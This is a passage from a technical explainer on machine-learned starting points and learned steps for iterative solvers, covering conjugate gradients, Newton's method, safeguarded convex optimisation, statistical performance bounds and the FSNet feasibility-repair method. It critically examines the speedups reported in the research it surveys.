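error after k iterations ≤ 2 × ((√κ − 1) / (√κ + 1))^k × starting error

The prediction affects only the starting error. The middle factor, which sets the rate of convergence, depends only on the matrix. With κ = 10⁴ it is 99/101, so each iteration reduces the bound by about 2%. A start 100 times closer to the solution therefore saves ln(100)/0.02 ≈ 230 iterations, however accurate the final answer has to be. The table gives the number of iterations the bound requires, with the target error as a fraction of the error when starting from zero.

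| Target error | From zero | From a start 100 times closer | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 380 | 150 | 61% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 610 | 380 | 38% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 956 | 725 | 24% |

A *preconditioner* can reduce the number of iterations much more than a predicted starting point can. It is an approximate inverse of A that takes little computation and turns the system into an equivalent one with a smaller condition number κ. If it lowers κ from 10⁴ to 100, the bound for a target of 10⁻⁸ falls from 956 iterations to about 95, though each iteration takes more computation. A prediction would have to be about 30 million times closer to the solution than zero is to achieve the same reduction on its own.

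The bound describes the worst case. The actual number of iterations depends on the direction of the initial error as well as its size, so a closer start can take more iterations. Suppose the equations are x₁ = 1 and 100 × x₂ = 0. Starting from zero, the residual is (1, 0), and a single step along it reaches the solution (1, 0). If a network instead predicts (0.9, 0.001), the start is ten times closer, but the residual is (0.1, −0.1). This has components in both directions, which A stretches by different amounts, so conjugate gradients needs two steps.

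In their October 2026 review, *An overview of machine learning-enhanced iterative methods*, Meng, Zhao and Heinlein find no general theory guaranteeing that a learned starting point saves iterations or time, despite reported savings in many experiments. They also note that most networks are trained to minimise prediction error, not the solver's work. One exception they describe is a method by Arisaka and Li, which trains on a smooth approximation of the number of iterations.

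Starting from a network's prediction may reduce computation for smooth physical problems. Networks tend to learn the broad, slowly varying part of a solution first, while simple iterative methods remove broad errors slowly and fine, rapidly varying ones quickly. The network can therefore supply the broad part, and the iterative method can remove the fine errors that remain.

### Savings in experiments

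*NOWS* (neural operator warm starts), by Eshaghi, Anitescu and colleagues (2025), reports the broadest set of experiments. They compared solvers with and without a predicted start, keeping the grid, tolerance and stopping rule the same. For the Poisson equation on a square, they used 2,000 random source terms not used to train the network and grids from 64 × 64 to 512 × 512. The predicted start saved roughly 30% to 40% of the iterations on the coarsest grid and more than 50% in many cases on finer ones.

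They also tested four other problems:

- For *Darcy flow*, the seepage of a fluid through porous ground, the prediction saved time with each of the four preconditioners that they tried.
- For elastic plates with irregular holes, it cut both iterations and running time by about 90% on 50 test shapes.
- For the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid motion, the mean time fell from 9.62 to 4.75 seconds, with savings between 42% and 53% on individual cases.
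- For a rising plume of smoke, where the solver has to find the pressure at every time step, total iterations fell from 69,703 to 17,438 and the mean time from 295 to 94 seconds. The network had trained on a 64 × 64 grid and ran on a 256 × 256 one.

Eshaghi and colleagues claim time savings of 25% to 90% and a "two- to ten-fold" reduction in iterations. The two-fold figure is too high for the low end, because saving 30% of the iterations is only a 1.4-fold reduction. Savings shrank slightly at tighter tolerances, as the bound suggests. The times include running the network but exclude training it and generating its data, so the method saves time overall only for users who solve many similar problems.

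Wang and colleagues use a *pretrained finite element method*. Their network takes a cloud of points as input instead of a regular grid, which suits irregular shapes, and it trains on the energy alone. On elastic plates with random holes, the mean number of conjugate-gradient iterations at a tolerance of 10⁻³ fell from 520 to 83. It fell from 910 to 99 when the material and the load also varied, and from 40.9 to 15.0 on three-dimensional lattice structures with 262,144 elements. If the prediction passes the residual test, the system can also skip the solver, in which case it works by test and replace.

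The paper attributes "unlimited generalization" to this method because the finite-element solver works on any input. That is true of the method's correctness but not its speed.

In *FEVessel*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to three-dimensional pressure vessels and measured the effect of the tolerance. Over 500 test vessels, the predicted starting points had a mean relative residual of 0.021, compared with 1 for the zero start. They tested the predictions using conjugate gradients both alone and with a *multigrid* preconditioner, which speeds up the solver by correcting broad errors on coarser versions of the problem. The table gives the mean number of iterations and the speedup in total running time.

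| Solver | Tolerance | From zero | From prediction | Speedup in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10⁻² | 647 | 7 | 71.9 |
| Plain | 10⁻³ | 829 | 249 | 3.9 |
| Plain | 10⁻⁴ | 1,598 | 1,529 | 1.02 |
| With multigrid | 10⁻² | 12.0 | 1.2 | 1.51 |
| With multigrid | 10⁻³ | 19.9 | 5.3 | 1.55 |
| With multigrid | 10⁻⁴ | 27.4 | 10.4 | 1.53 |

For the plain solver, almost all the benefit disappears between tolerances of 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴. Sun and colleagues explain the decline with a proof that a warm start saves a fixed number of iterations, which becomes a smaller share of the total as the tolerance tightens. The proof covers methods that shrink the error by the same factor in every iteration, and they use the bound above to extend it to conjugate gradients. Their measurements do not fit this extension. The warm start saved the plain solver 640 iterations at the loosest tolerance, 580 at the middle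 one and only 69 at the tightest. At the tightest, the theory predicts a saving of 42%, but the table shows 4%. The bound gives only an upper limit on each iteration count, and the difference between two upper limits need not equal the actual saving.

Sun and colleagues also propose using the network when the mesh is so distorted that the finite-element solver fails. The untrusted predictor then becomes the fallback, instead of the solver. On such meshes, its mean error over 30 vessels was between 1.5% and 3.7%, measured against solutions on good meshes. If some elements are inside out, the software cannot set up the system Ax = b, so there is no residual to check. The user then has only a statistical guarantee, which is limited to vessels like those in the test.

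### Whether the classical baselines were strong enough

In 2024, McGreivy and Hakim criticised machine learning research on fluid equations for measuring speedups against weak classical baselines. For a fair comparison, both methods should reach the same accuracy, and the classical method should be a good choice for the problem.

Solver runs with and without a warm start can be compared at the same accuracy, because both continue to the same tolerance. This isn't true when a solver is compared with a network alone. Sun and colleagues report that their network is 177 times faster than the finite-element solver, but the network's output has a mean relative residual of 0.021, while the solver runs to a tolerance of 10⁻³.

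The choice of baseline solver is a bigger problem. Eshaghi and colleagues compared their method with conjugate gradients, either plain or with fairly simple preconditioners, and left multigrid to future work. Multigrid is a standard choice for the Poisson equation on a square, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of unknowns. Savings over plain conjugate gradients are therefore weak evidence of how much someone with a better solver would gain.

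Sun and colleagues include a strong baseline, against which the speedup is only about 1.5. The 9.2 speedup in their abstract is for multigrid alone at a tolerance of 10⁻³, where the prediction cut the iterations from 195 to 17.6. Conjugate gradients with a well-configured multigrid preconditioner needed only 19.9 iterations from an initial guess of zero, so choosing the better classical solver removes nearly as many iterations as the network does.

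The classical solver with multigrid took 2.30 seconds per vessel at a tolerance of 10⁻³, so a speedup of 1.55 saves about 0.8 seconds. Training took 29.4 hours, so an engineer would have to analyse about 130,000 vessels before the time saved exceeded the training time.

Starting from zero can itself be a weak baseline. In a simulation over time, the solution from the previous step is a good starting point that requires no extra computation. Solvers can also start from an interpolated coarse-grid solution, or reuse search directions from earlier, related systems. Meng and colleagues say that a systematic comparison between learned starts and such classical techniques for sequences of systems is still needed. The later studies therefore only partly answer the criticism. They show that warm starts can save time at equal accuracy, but the gain over the one strong baseline among them is modest.

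### Learned corrections inside the iteration

A warm start uses the network once, to choose the solver's starting point. A network can also change every step of the solver, which may speed up its progress, but the solver's convergence proof may then no longer apply.

An early example is the work of Hsieh and colleagues from 2019, which Meng and colleagues describe. It starts from a classical iteration that replaces x with Φ₀(x) and has the solution x* as a *fixed point*, so that Φ₀(x*) = x*. A learned operator H then adds a correction:

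new x = Φ₀(x) + H(Φ₀(x) − x)

H is a convolutional network without bias terms or activation functions, so it is linear, and its output does not change the boundary values. At the solution x*, the classical step Φ₀(x*) − x* is zero. Because H is linear, it maps this zero step to a zero correction, and x* remains a fixed point whatever weights the network has learned. With a bias term, the correction could be nonzero at the solution and move x away from it.

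A preserved fixed point does not ensure that the iteration gets there. Take the equation 2x = 4 and the classical step x + (4 − 2x)/4, which halves the error each time. Let H multiply the classical step by a learned number w. The error then changes by a factor of 1 − (1 + w)/2 in each iteration:

- With w = 1, the factor is 0 and the iteration reaches x = 2 at once.
- With w = 4, the factor is −1.5 and the iteration diverges.
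- With w = −1, the factor is 1 and x never moves, so every number is a fixed point.

The last case also shows why a solver should not stop merely because x has stopped changing. A residual test would reject every candidate except 2. Because H is linear, the factors by which errors grow or shrink depend on the matrix but not on b or the starting point, so one convergence analysis covers every heat supply for a given grid and boundary.

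Nonlinear networks are more flexible, but Meng and colleagues report that they generally lack convergence guarantees and can stall on unseen problems. One remedy in their review uses the network only to propose a direction, then computes the step length that minimises the residual. The residual cannot grow, because a step of length zero is always possible. It may still stop shrinking, in which case the system needs a classical step to make progress. The next section develops this idea for optimisation.

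### Nonlinear equations with several solutions

If a material stretches like rubber or a fluid's own motion carries it along, the discretised equations are nonlinear. Newton's method, which found √2000 in the first section, solves a linear approximation of the equations near the current guess, uses the solution as the next guess and repeats. For a single equation F(y) = 0, each step replaces the guess y with y − F(y)/F′(y).

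Unlike conjugate gradients, Newton's method does not converge from every starting point. For the equation arctan(y) = 0, whose only solution is 0, starting from y = 1 gives −0.57, 0.12 and −0.001. Starting from y = 1.5 gives −1.69, 2.32 and −5.11, and the values keep growing in magnitude. When Jiang and colleagues started Newton's method from a noisy guess in experiments on a nonlinear wave equation, its residual grew beyond 10²⁰. They point out that the region from which the method reliably converges shrinks as the problem becomes worse conditioned or more strongly curved.

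A bad prediction can therefore make the solver fail on a problem it would have solved from its usual starting point, so the system needs a fallback that doesn't use the prediction.

For deforming structures, the usual safeguard is to apply the load in small steps and solve for each in turn. Wang and colleagues skip these steps because their network predicts the shape under the full load. Starting from this prediction cut the mean number of Newton iterations from 4.90 to 1.34 on a rubber-like beam and from 8.38 to 1.55 on a tapered panel. The classical baseline, which started from zero, also had to apply the full load in one step. It needed so few iterations that these loads seem to be mild, so the results do not show how the network would perform on loads that need many steps.

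In these tests, the prediction could have a larger residual than the zero start but be much closer to the solution. Discarding every prediction with a larger residual than the default start would therefore lose some useful ones.

Newton's method can also converge to a solution that the user did not want, like the negative square root of 2000. Water in a level channel can carry the same energy at two depths. For a flow of about 5.1 cubic metres per second per metre of width, and a suitable energy, the depth y in metres satisfies

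y + 4/(3y²) = 7/3

Both y = 1 and y = 2 satisfy this equation exactly. The first is a shallow, fast flow and the second a deep, slow one. The starting point decides which one Newton's method finds:

| Predicted depth | Next three values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.931, 0.990, 0.9998 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.096, 2.003, 2.000 | 2 |
| 1.4 | 10.38, 2.30, 2.02 | 2 |

The prediction 1.4 is closer to 1 than to 2, but the curve is almost flat there, so the first step overshoots to more than 10 metres. The residual test accepts both results, which is correct if the specification requires only a solution of the equation.

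In this example, the network affects the answer as well as the running time. If the engineer needs the deep flow, the specification must require it. The two kinds of flow meet at a depth of about 1.39 metres, so the checker can also require y to be above that value and send anything else to a fallback that starts from a large depth. For a structure with thousands of unknowns, the engineer may not know how many solutions there are or how to tell them apart. Increasing the load in small steps helps, because the computed solutions usually follow the shape the structure would take as the load grows. Starting from a prediction for the full load can lead to a different equilibrium with an equally small residual.

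## Convex optimisation with learned steps and a safeguard

Newton's method can converge to the wrong solution when the equations have several. Convex problems avoid this difficulty because every local minimum is also a global minimum. Solving a convex problem means finding the lowest value of a convex function over a convex set. A function is *convex* if the line segment between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, and a set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Engineers solve convex problems to choose a drone's motor commands many times a second, and to recover sharp images from blurred ones.

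### Fixed-point iterations

Most solvers for large convex problems repeat a single step. Let T(x) be the point that the step produces from x. The designer chooses T so that its fixed points, where T(x) = x, are exactly the solutions. Gradient descent, for example, subtracts a multiple of the slope from x. The function f(x) = x² has slope 2x, so with a multiple of 1/4 the step is T(x) = x − 2x/4 = x/2. From 8, the solver moves to 4, 2, 1 and so on towards the minimum at 0.

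A theorem by Krasnosel'skii and Mann from the 1950s guarantees convergence from every starting point if T has a fixed point and is *averaged*. An averaged step goes part of the way from x to Q(x), where Q never increases the distance between two points. Going all the way to Q(x) each time may never converge. For example, Q(x) = −x preserves all distances but sends 8 to −8 and back forever, while going halfway reaches 0 in one step.

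The theorem still applies when a model predicts only the solver's starting point, because T is unchanged. A learned update rule replaces T, so the theorem no longer applies and the solver can diverge, as it can with the learned corrections in the previous section.

### What learned starting points save

Sambharya, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Warm-Start Fixed-Point Optimization Algorithms*, trained networks to predict starting points for several convex solvers. During training they ran k solver steps from each prediction and scored the result, so the network learned to predict starts that suit the solver. The score was either the distance to a known solution or the *fixed-point residual*, which is the size of T(x) − x. They tried both scores with five values of k from 0 to 60, making ten networks per problem. The table gives the mean number of iterations to reach a residual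 of 0.001. "Nearest neighbour" means starting from the stored solution of the most similar training problem.

| Problem | From zero | Nearest neighbour | Best network | Saving over zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter control | 2,262 | 1,210 | 277 | 88% |
| Image deblurring | 1,348 | 1,253 | 171 | 87% |
| Tracking a vehicle from noisy positions | 142 | 139 | 73 | 49% |
| Unconstrained quadratic | 515 | 510 | 262 | 49% |
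| Lasso (regression with few non-zero coefficients) | 301 | 262 | 207 | 31% |

Picking the best of ten networks from the test results makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The quadcopter result is still strong compared with the usual practice in control, which reuses the previous solution shifted by one time step and needed 1,416 iterations.

A bad choice of training score can slow the solver down. With a quadcopter network trained to minimise the residual after 15 steps, the solver reached a residual of 0.01 in 79 iterations instead of 682. But it needed 5,728 iterations to reach 0.001, more than twice as many as when it started from zero. The solver took 35.9 ms from this network's predictions, 12.0 ms from zero and 0.77 ms from the best network's predictions. All three runs had to pass the same stopping test, so the bad network affected only the solving time.

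As with conjugate gradients, two starting points equally far from the solution can need very different numbers of iterations, and constraints alone can cause the difference. In their 2023 preprint, Sambharya and colleagues minimise 5x₁² + x₂²/2 with both variables required to be at least zero. Each iteration takes a gradient step and then sets any negative entry to zero. With the best constant step size, 2/11, the gradient step from (1, 0) leads to (−0.82, 0), and setting the negative entry to zero gives the solution, (0, 0), in one iteration. Starting from (0, 1), which is equally far away, the solver takes 23 iterations to get within 0.01 of the solution.

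### A safeguard based on the residual

Learned updates risk divergence, but they can save many iterations. *Sparse coding* is the task of recovering a signal with few non-zero entries from noisy measurements. After ten iterations, the median squared error was about 91% of the signal's energy with ISTA, a classical method, and about 1/23,000 of it with GLISTA, a learned variant. These figures come from *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (Sambharya and Stellato, 2024).

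To keep such gains safely, Heaton, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization*, check every learned update before using it. Their method needs a classical averaged step T as the fallback, a fixed number α between 0 and 1, and a reference value μ, which starts as the residual of the starting point. From the current point x, each iteration works as follows:

1. The learned rule proposes a point y.
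2. The method computes the residual of y, ‖y − T(y)‖.
3. If this residual is at most α × μ, the method moves to y. Otherwise it moves to T(x).
4. If the residual of the new point is at most α × μ, the method updates μ. Otherwise μ stays the same.

Heaton and colleagues offer five rules for the update. One sets μ to the new residual, another multiplies μ by a fixed factor below 1, and the others use averages or maxima of recent residuals. Because μ lags behind the current residual, the method can accept learned steps that temporarily increase the residual, and good learned algorithms sometimes need such steps.

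For f(x) = x² with the halving step, the residual of x is |x|/2. With α = 0.9 and a starting point of 8, μ is 4 and the threshold is 3.6. If the network proposes 1, the residual is 0.5 and the method accepts it. Under the first rule, μ then becomes 0.5 and the threshold becomes 0.45. If the network next proposes 10, the residual is 5, so the method rejects it and takes the halving step from 1 to 0.5.

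The convergence theorem has these assumptions:

- The problem has a solution, and the fixed points of T are exactly the solutions.
- T is averaged.
- The residual grows without limit as x moves away to infinity.
- If the method accepts infinitely many learned steps, μ tends to zero. All five rules ensure this.

Under these assumptions, the distance from the current point to the set of solutions tends to zero, whatever the network proposes. If the method accepts only finitely many proposals, it eventually runs T alone, and the classical theorem applies. If it accepts infinitely many, their residuals tend to zero because μ does. The third assumption keeps the accepted points in a bounded region, so they approach the set of solutions. The fallback steps in between don't move the point away again, because an averaged step never increases the distance to a solution.

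The third assumption fails for some convex functions. Adding a small multiple of ‖x‖² to the function restores it but slightly changes the problem. The theorem also doesn't bound the speed of convergence, so a network could waste any number of iterations before the points come close to a solution. In one experiment on problems unlike the training data, however, the safeguard was triggered only at iterations 2, 7 and 12.

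### A safeguard based on the loss

Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022), in *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, choose between a learned step and a gradient descent step by comparing function values. From x, the learned rule gives y and gradient descent gives z. The method moves to y if f(y) < f(z), and otherwise to z. For example, take f(x) = x² and a gradient step that halves x. From x = 8, if the learned rule gives 1, the method moves to 1 rather than 4, because 1 < 16. From x = 1, if the learned rule gives 10, the method moves to 0.5, because 100 > 0.25.

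The two guards can give different results for the same proposal. Suppose the network proposes moving from 8 to 6. The residual at 6 is 3, below the threshold of 3.6, so the residual-based guard accepts the proposal. The loss-based guard rejects it because its loss of 36 is higher than the fallback's 16.

The convergence proof for the loss-based guard assumes that f curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, that its slope changes at a limited rate, and that the step size is small enough. The stricter test bounds the excess of f over its minimum after any number of steps. If the fallback reduces this excess by a fixed factor from every point, each guarded step reduces it by at least that factor. In the example, f falls at least fourfold per step, so ten steps from x = 8 leave x within 0.008 of the minimum, whatever the network proposes.

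The loss-based guard also takes less time than testing the residual of y, which requires another gradient that is available only after the network has proposed y. Function values take less work, and the learned and classical proposals can be computed in parallel. But comparing function values is not enough in a constrained problem, because a point that violates the constraints can have a very low value.

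Vítků and colleagues tested their guard on training neural networks, which is not a convex problem. The learned optimiser alone made fast progress for about 1,000 steps and then diverged, while the guarded version switched to gradient descent and kept improving. In another test, on data unlike what the optimiser was trained on, the guarded version also began to diverge after 20,000 steps. They suspect noise, because they estimated each loss from ten small batches of data. Close to a minimum, the two losses the guard compares can differ by less than the estimation error, and the guard then accepts bad steps.

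### Stopping with an answer, or with proof that none exists

Neither safeguard determines when to stop. The usual test accepts x when its fixed-point residual is below a tolerance. If T shrinks all distances by a factor c below 1, the distance to the solution is at most the residual divided by 1 − c. This bound is twice the residual for the halving step and 1,000 times the residual for c = 0.999. If T is only averaged, there may be no such bound. For example, with f(x) = x⁴ and a gradient multiple of 0.1, the point 0.1 has a residual of 0.0004, and its distance to the solution is 250 times that.

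The *duality gap* measures the quality of an answer more directly. As with the prices in the assignment problem, legal dual variables give a lower bound on the cost of every allowed answer. The gap is the candidate's cost minus that bound. Consider minimising x² subject to x ≥ 1. For any price y ≥ 0, every allowed x satisfies

x² ≥ x² − y(x − 1) ≥ y − y²/4

Suppose the solver returns x = 1.1 and y = 1.8. The objective value is 1.21 and the lower bound is 0.99, so the objective value is at most 0.22 above the minimum. (The true excess is 0.21.) The gap between the two values limits the excess however x and y were produced, as long as x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 0. The test is incomplete, because a poor y can leave a large gap even when x is optimal. For example, the gap is 1 when x = 1 and y = 0.

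If a problem has no solution, T has no fixed point and the residual test may never succeed. The user then cannot tell an impossible problem from a slow one, so a solver should also look for a certificate of infeasibility. Suppose the constraints are x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≥ 1. Adding the last two gives x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2, which contradicts the first. The certificate is the set of weights on the constraints, here 1, 1 and 1, and a checker only needs to add up the weighted constraints. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such weights exist for every impossible system of linear inequalities. With curved constraints, some borderline impossible problems have no certificate of this form.

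OSQP, the solver in the quadcopter experiments, finds these weights in the differences between successive points. Learned steps could disturb those differences. The convergence theorem of Heaton and colleagues assumes that a solution exists, so it does not cover this case, but their safeguard still helps. Suppose no point has a residual below some positive number. Under the rule that multiplies μ by a fixed factor, each accepted proposal lowers the threshold, so after finitely many acceptances no proposal can pass. From then on only T runs, and the classical detection method works as usual.

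### When the solver has to stop early

A drone's controller may have to solve a new optimisation problem every 50 ms. When the time is up, it must send a command to the motors, even if the solver has not converged. If the solver has time for only 15 steps, a proof that it converges in the limit guarantees nothing about its answer.

Sambharya and colleagues simulated this by allowing 15 iterations per control problem. The quadcopter followed its reference path more closely with learned starting points than with previous solutions or nearest neighbours. But the network in this test needed 14 iterations on average to reach a residual of 0.1, and 26 to reach 0.01. Many of its commands therefore came from unconverged answers, which can violate limits on speed or thrust. The controller can compute the residual at the deadline and reject such an answer, but then it needs a safe command to use instead.

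Classical worst-case theory does bound the residual after k steps, but the bounds are often too weak to use. Sambharya and Stellato instead estimate how often the solver fails. They choose a number of steps k and a tolerance, run the solver on N sample problems, and record the share r̂ that miss the tolerance. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of samples, the true failure rate r then satisfies

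r̂ ln(r̂/r) + (1 − r̂) ln((1 − r̂)/(1 − r)) ≤ ln(2/δ) / N

If none of the samples fail, this simplifies to r ≤ 1 − (δ/2)^(1/N). For δ = 0.0001, the bound is 63% with 10 samples, 9.4% with 100 and 0.99% with 1,000, and it stays above zero for any number of samples.

The table gives the number of iterations within which 99% of problems reach a residual of 0.01, for classical solvers.

| Problem | Measured | Bound from 1,000 samples | Estimated worst-case bound |
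|---|---|---|---|
| Image deblurring | 320 | 508 | 80,932 |
| Vehicle tracking | 150 | 162 | 64 million |
| Quadcopter control | 1,504 | 1,995 | 83 million |

For learned solvers, the researchers cannot use this bound directly, because the network has trained on the same samples and may fail more often on new ones. They use a *PAC-Bayes* bound instead. The weights become random, drawn from a distribution P around the trained values, and the bound includes a penalty for the difference between P and a distribution P₀ centred independently of the data. In its basic form, the right-hand side of the inequality becomes

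(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(N/δ)) / N

where KL measures how much P differs from P₀, and both failure rates become averages over P. Sambharya and Stellato train the network to make the resulting bound small, using 50,000 sample problems.

On sparse coding, the bound for GLISTA was close to its measured performance. After ten steps, the squared error was at most 1/11,000 of the signal's energy on 95% of test problems, and the bound guaranteed at most 1/5,000. GLISTA had only 50 learned parameters. For LISTA, an earlier method with about 3.9 million, the penalty was so large that the bound guaranteed almost nothing.

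These guarantees are statistical, so a bound of 1% on the failure rate does not identify which problems will fail or limit how bad their answers will be. The bound also holds only if new problems are drawn independently from the same distribution as the samples. Sambharya and Stellato met this condition by drawing quadcopter problems at random from a large collection, but in flight each problem depends on the previous command. A 100-second flight involves 2,000 problems, so a 1% failure rate would mean about 20 failures, and a gust of wind could make them consecutive. The bound is more useful if the controller also checks the residual of each answer, because it then estimates how often the controller will need its fallback.

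Sucker and Ochs (2024) argue in *A Generalization Result for Convergence in Learning-to-Optimize* that safeguards restrict a learned algorithm until it performs much like a hand-designed one. They remove the safeguard and bound the probability that the algorithm converges. Because nobody can observe convergence in a finite run, they estimate how often the run has other properties that together imply it. Their result also covers many non-convex problems, but it depends on the distribution in the same way.

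### Guarantees built into the learned algorithm

Work from 2025 and 2026 restricts what the network can learn, so that the algorithm needs no fallback. In *Learning to accelerate Krasnosel'skii-Mann fixed-point iterations with guarantees* (Martin and Belgioioso, 2026), the network adds a correction to each classical step. The iteration converges to the set of solutions from any starting point if the sizes of the corrections have a finite sum. For example, suppose the classical step halves the current value and the network adds useless corrections of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Starting from 8, the solver goes to 5, 3, 1.75 and 1, and still approaches 0. If the correction were 1 at every step, it would approach 2 instead. *Learning to optimize with guarantees* (2025) treats the narrower class of algorithms whose error shrinks by a constant factor per step.

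Finite-sum corrections rule out some slowly converging algorithms. Martin and Belgioioso prove that these corrections still include every algorithm that converges fast enough near a solution, under an extra condition that links the residual to the distance from a solution. Useless corrections can still delay convergence for a long time, so the convergence guarantee does not help with a deadline.

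*Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness* (Sambharya, Bok and colleagues, 2025) does address deadlines. For each step, the method learns little more than a step size and a momentum value, which controls how much of the previous movement to repeat. These numbers are the same for every problem, so the researchers can compute the worst possible result after K steps before anyone uses the algorithm. They add this worst case to the training objective.

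Checking the whole sequence of steps in advance allows individual steps that increase the error, because only the final error matters. For example, on the functions cx²/2, where the curvature c can be anything from 1 to 10, a gradient step of size s multiplies x by 1 − sc. Two steps of the best constant size, 2/11, leave at most 67% of the starting error. Steps of 0.115 and 0.431 leave at most about 50%, even though the second alone can more than triple the error when c = 10. The loss-based guard would reject that second step if it came first.

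For general convex functions, the calculation uses *performance estimation*, which treats finding the function on which the algorithm does worst as an optimisation problem (*Empirical and computer-aided robustness analysis of long-step and accelerated methods*, 2025). For many classes of functions, this problem is equivalent to a *semidefinite program*, a type of convex problem that standard solvers can handle. Dual variables for this program certify the worst-case bound (*Peppy*, 2026), so a checker can confirm it without solving the program again.

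The guarantee covers every problem in the class after a fixed number of steps and requires no assumption about how often each problem occurs. Sambharya, Bok and colleagues needed only ten training problems per experiment, where many learned optimisers need thousands. However, the predictor is much less flexible than a neural network that adjusts to each problem. The certificate is also slow to compute: Sambharya and Stellato needed almost an hour to certify 70 iterations of one class of classical algorithms, and found the method impractical beyond about 100.

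A worst-case bound usually limits the final residual to a multiple of the distance between the starting point and the solution. An engineer who needs an absolute limit must also know the largest possible distance. For the worst-case figures in the table above, Sambharya and Stellato took the largest solution among their sample problems and added 10%. A new problem whose solution is farther away than that could exceed those limits.

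## Hard optimisation problems where feasibility is easier to check than optimality

A convex solver can usually prove how close its answer is to the optimum by using the duality gap described in the previous section. For many other problems, a checker can quickly confirm that an answer satisfies every constraint but not that it is optimal, so feasibility and objective value need separate guarantees.

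### Running a power grid at the lowest cost

Grid operators must repeatedly decide how much power each generator should produce. Switchgear Magazine's *MIT develops faster power flow solver* explains that they use *alternating current (AC) optimal power flow* to find the cheapest outputs that overload no equipment and satisfy all voltage and balance conditions.

The equations of the grid make the problem hard. Each connection point, or *bus*, has a voltage V and an angle θ, which describes the timing of its alternating voltage. A line without resistance carries

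P = B × V₁ × V₂ × sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

from bus 1 to bus 2, where B depends on the line. At every bus, the power produced minus the power used must equal the power that leaves through the lines. Similar equations hold for *reactive power*, which moves back and forth without doing useful work. Generators, voltages and lines also have limits.

A program checks a candidate solution by substituting its voltages, angles and generator outputs into the power-flow equations and operating limits, then recording the largest violation. The work grows only in proportion to the number of buses and lines.

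Computing the candidate's cost is just as easy, but proving that no feasible candidate costs less is much harder. Suppose a line with B = 4 joins a generator to a town that needs 2 units of power, and both voltages are 1. The angle difference δ must satisfy 4 sin δ = 2, so it can be 30° or 150°. At 90°, halfway between them, the line would carry 4 units. The feasible set is therefore not convex, and in a larger grid it can have several separate regions, each with its own local minimum. Finding the lowest-cost point in one region doesn't show whether another region contains a better one. Dual prices give a lower bound on the cost, but the bound may stay below the cost of every feasible point, so an optimal candidate may still lack a proof of optimality.

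### A prediction followed by a repair step

Nguyen and Donti (2025), in *FSNet*, combine a neural network with a step that repairs its answer. The network takes the data of a problem, such as the current demands, and predicts all the unknowns at once. The prediction usually violates some constraints. If the constraints are h(s) = 0 and g(s) ≤ 0, the total violation at a point s is

φ(s) = ‖h(s)‖² + ‖max(g(s), 0)‖²

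which is zero exactly when s is feasible. Starting from the prediction, the *feasibility-seeking step* moves s downhill on φ until the violation is very small.

This step ignores the objective, because φ contains only the constraints. MIT's *A faster problem-solving tool that guarantees feasibility* (2025) is therefore misleading when it says that the step continues "until it finds the best achievable answer". The repaired answer has a low objective value only if the network has learned to predict a good starting point. During training, Nguyen and Donti score each repaired answer by its objective value plus a penalty on its distance from the prediction. They update the network by backpropagating this score through the repair steps, which requires no solved examples.

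One of their experiments shows that answers can satisfy nearly all the constraints without being close to optimal. When they trained the network without backpropagating the score through the repair, the answers had almost no violations, but on three types of convex problem the objective values were on average 14%, 37% and 181% above the optimum.

### When the repair is guaranteed to work

The feasibility guarantee has three assumptions:

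- The problem has at least one feasible point.
- The slope of φ changes at a limited rate, L.
- The slope is steep wherever the violation is large. More exactly, ‖∇φ(s)‖² ≥ 2μ × (φ(s) − φ_min) for some μ > 0, where φ_min is the lowest value of φ. This is the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*.

Gradient descent with step size 1/L then multiplies φ by at most 1 − μ/L in each step. If μ/L = 0.1, for example, 132 steps reduce φ to less than a millionth of its starting value, whatever the network predicted. If the problem has no feasible point but the other assumptions hold, gradient descent converges to a point with the smallest possible violation.

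Linear constraints with a feasible point satisfy these assumptions, but power-flow equations need not. Suppose the line in the example also has a limit of 45° on its angle difference, so that only 30° is feasible. With δ in radians, the violation is

φ(δ) = (4 sin δ − 2)² + max(δ − π/4, 0)²

Gradient descent with small steps moves a prediction of 60° to 30°. Starting from 120°, it settles near 140.6°, a local minimum of φ. There the line carries 2.54 units instead of 2, and the angle is far over its limit.

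FSNet's stopping rule would accept this point, because it ends the repair when either φ or its slope is small. At 140.6° the slope is zero, but φ is about 3.1. A safe system therefore has to test φ itself after the repair and send failures to a fallback. Every accepted answer is then feasible to within the tolerance, even if the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition fails. The fallback is weaker than the ones in earlier sections, because a conventional solver for nonconvex problems can also get stuck without finding a feasible point.

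Nguyen and Donti report that FSNet also performed well on test problems that break the assumptions of their theorem. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the low constraint violations they measured on those problems.

### Speed, cost and violations in the tests

In the first version of the paper, Nguyen and Donti compared FSNet with a conventional solver on synthetic problems with 100 variables, using 2,000 test problems of each type. The table gives the speedup for solving one problem at a time and for solving many in parallel. Extra cost is relative to the solver's answer, so a negative value means that FSNet's answer had a lower cost. MIT says that the researchers also tested FSNet on power grid optimisation, but none of the problems in the table involves a power grid, so these figures do not show how FSNet would perform on one.

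| Problem type | Speedup, one at a time | Speedup, in parallel | Mean extra cost | Largest extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex, linear constraints | 0.8 | 31 | 0.015% | 0.04% |
| Convex, quadratic constraints | 6.1 | 104 | 0.035% | 0.36% |
| Convex, cone constraints | 18 | 1,126 | 0.16% | 1.4% |
| Nonconvex version of the first | 2.7 | 87 | 0.15% | 8.9% |
| Nonconvex version of the second | 37 | 981 | −0.67% | 8.8% |
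| Nonconvex version of the third | 117 | 2,995 | −2,300% | 67% |

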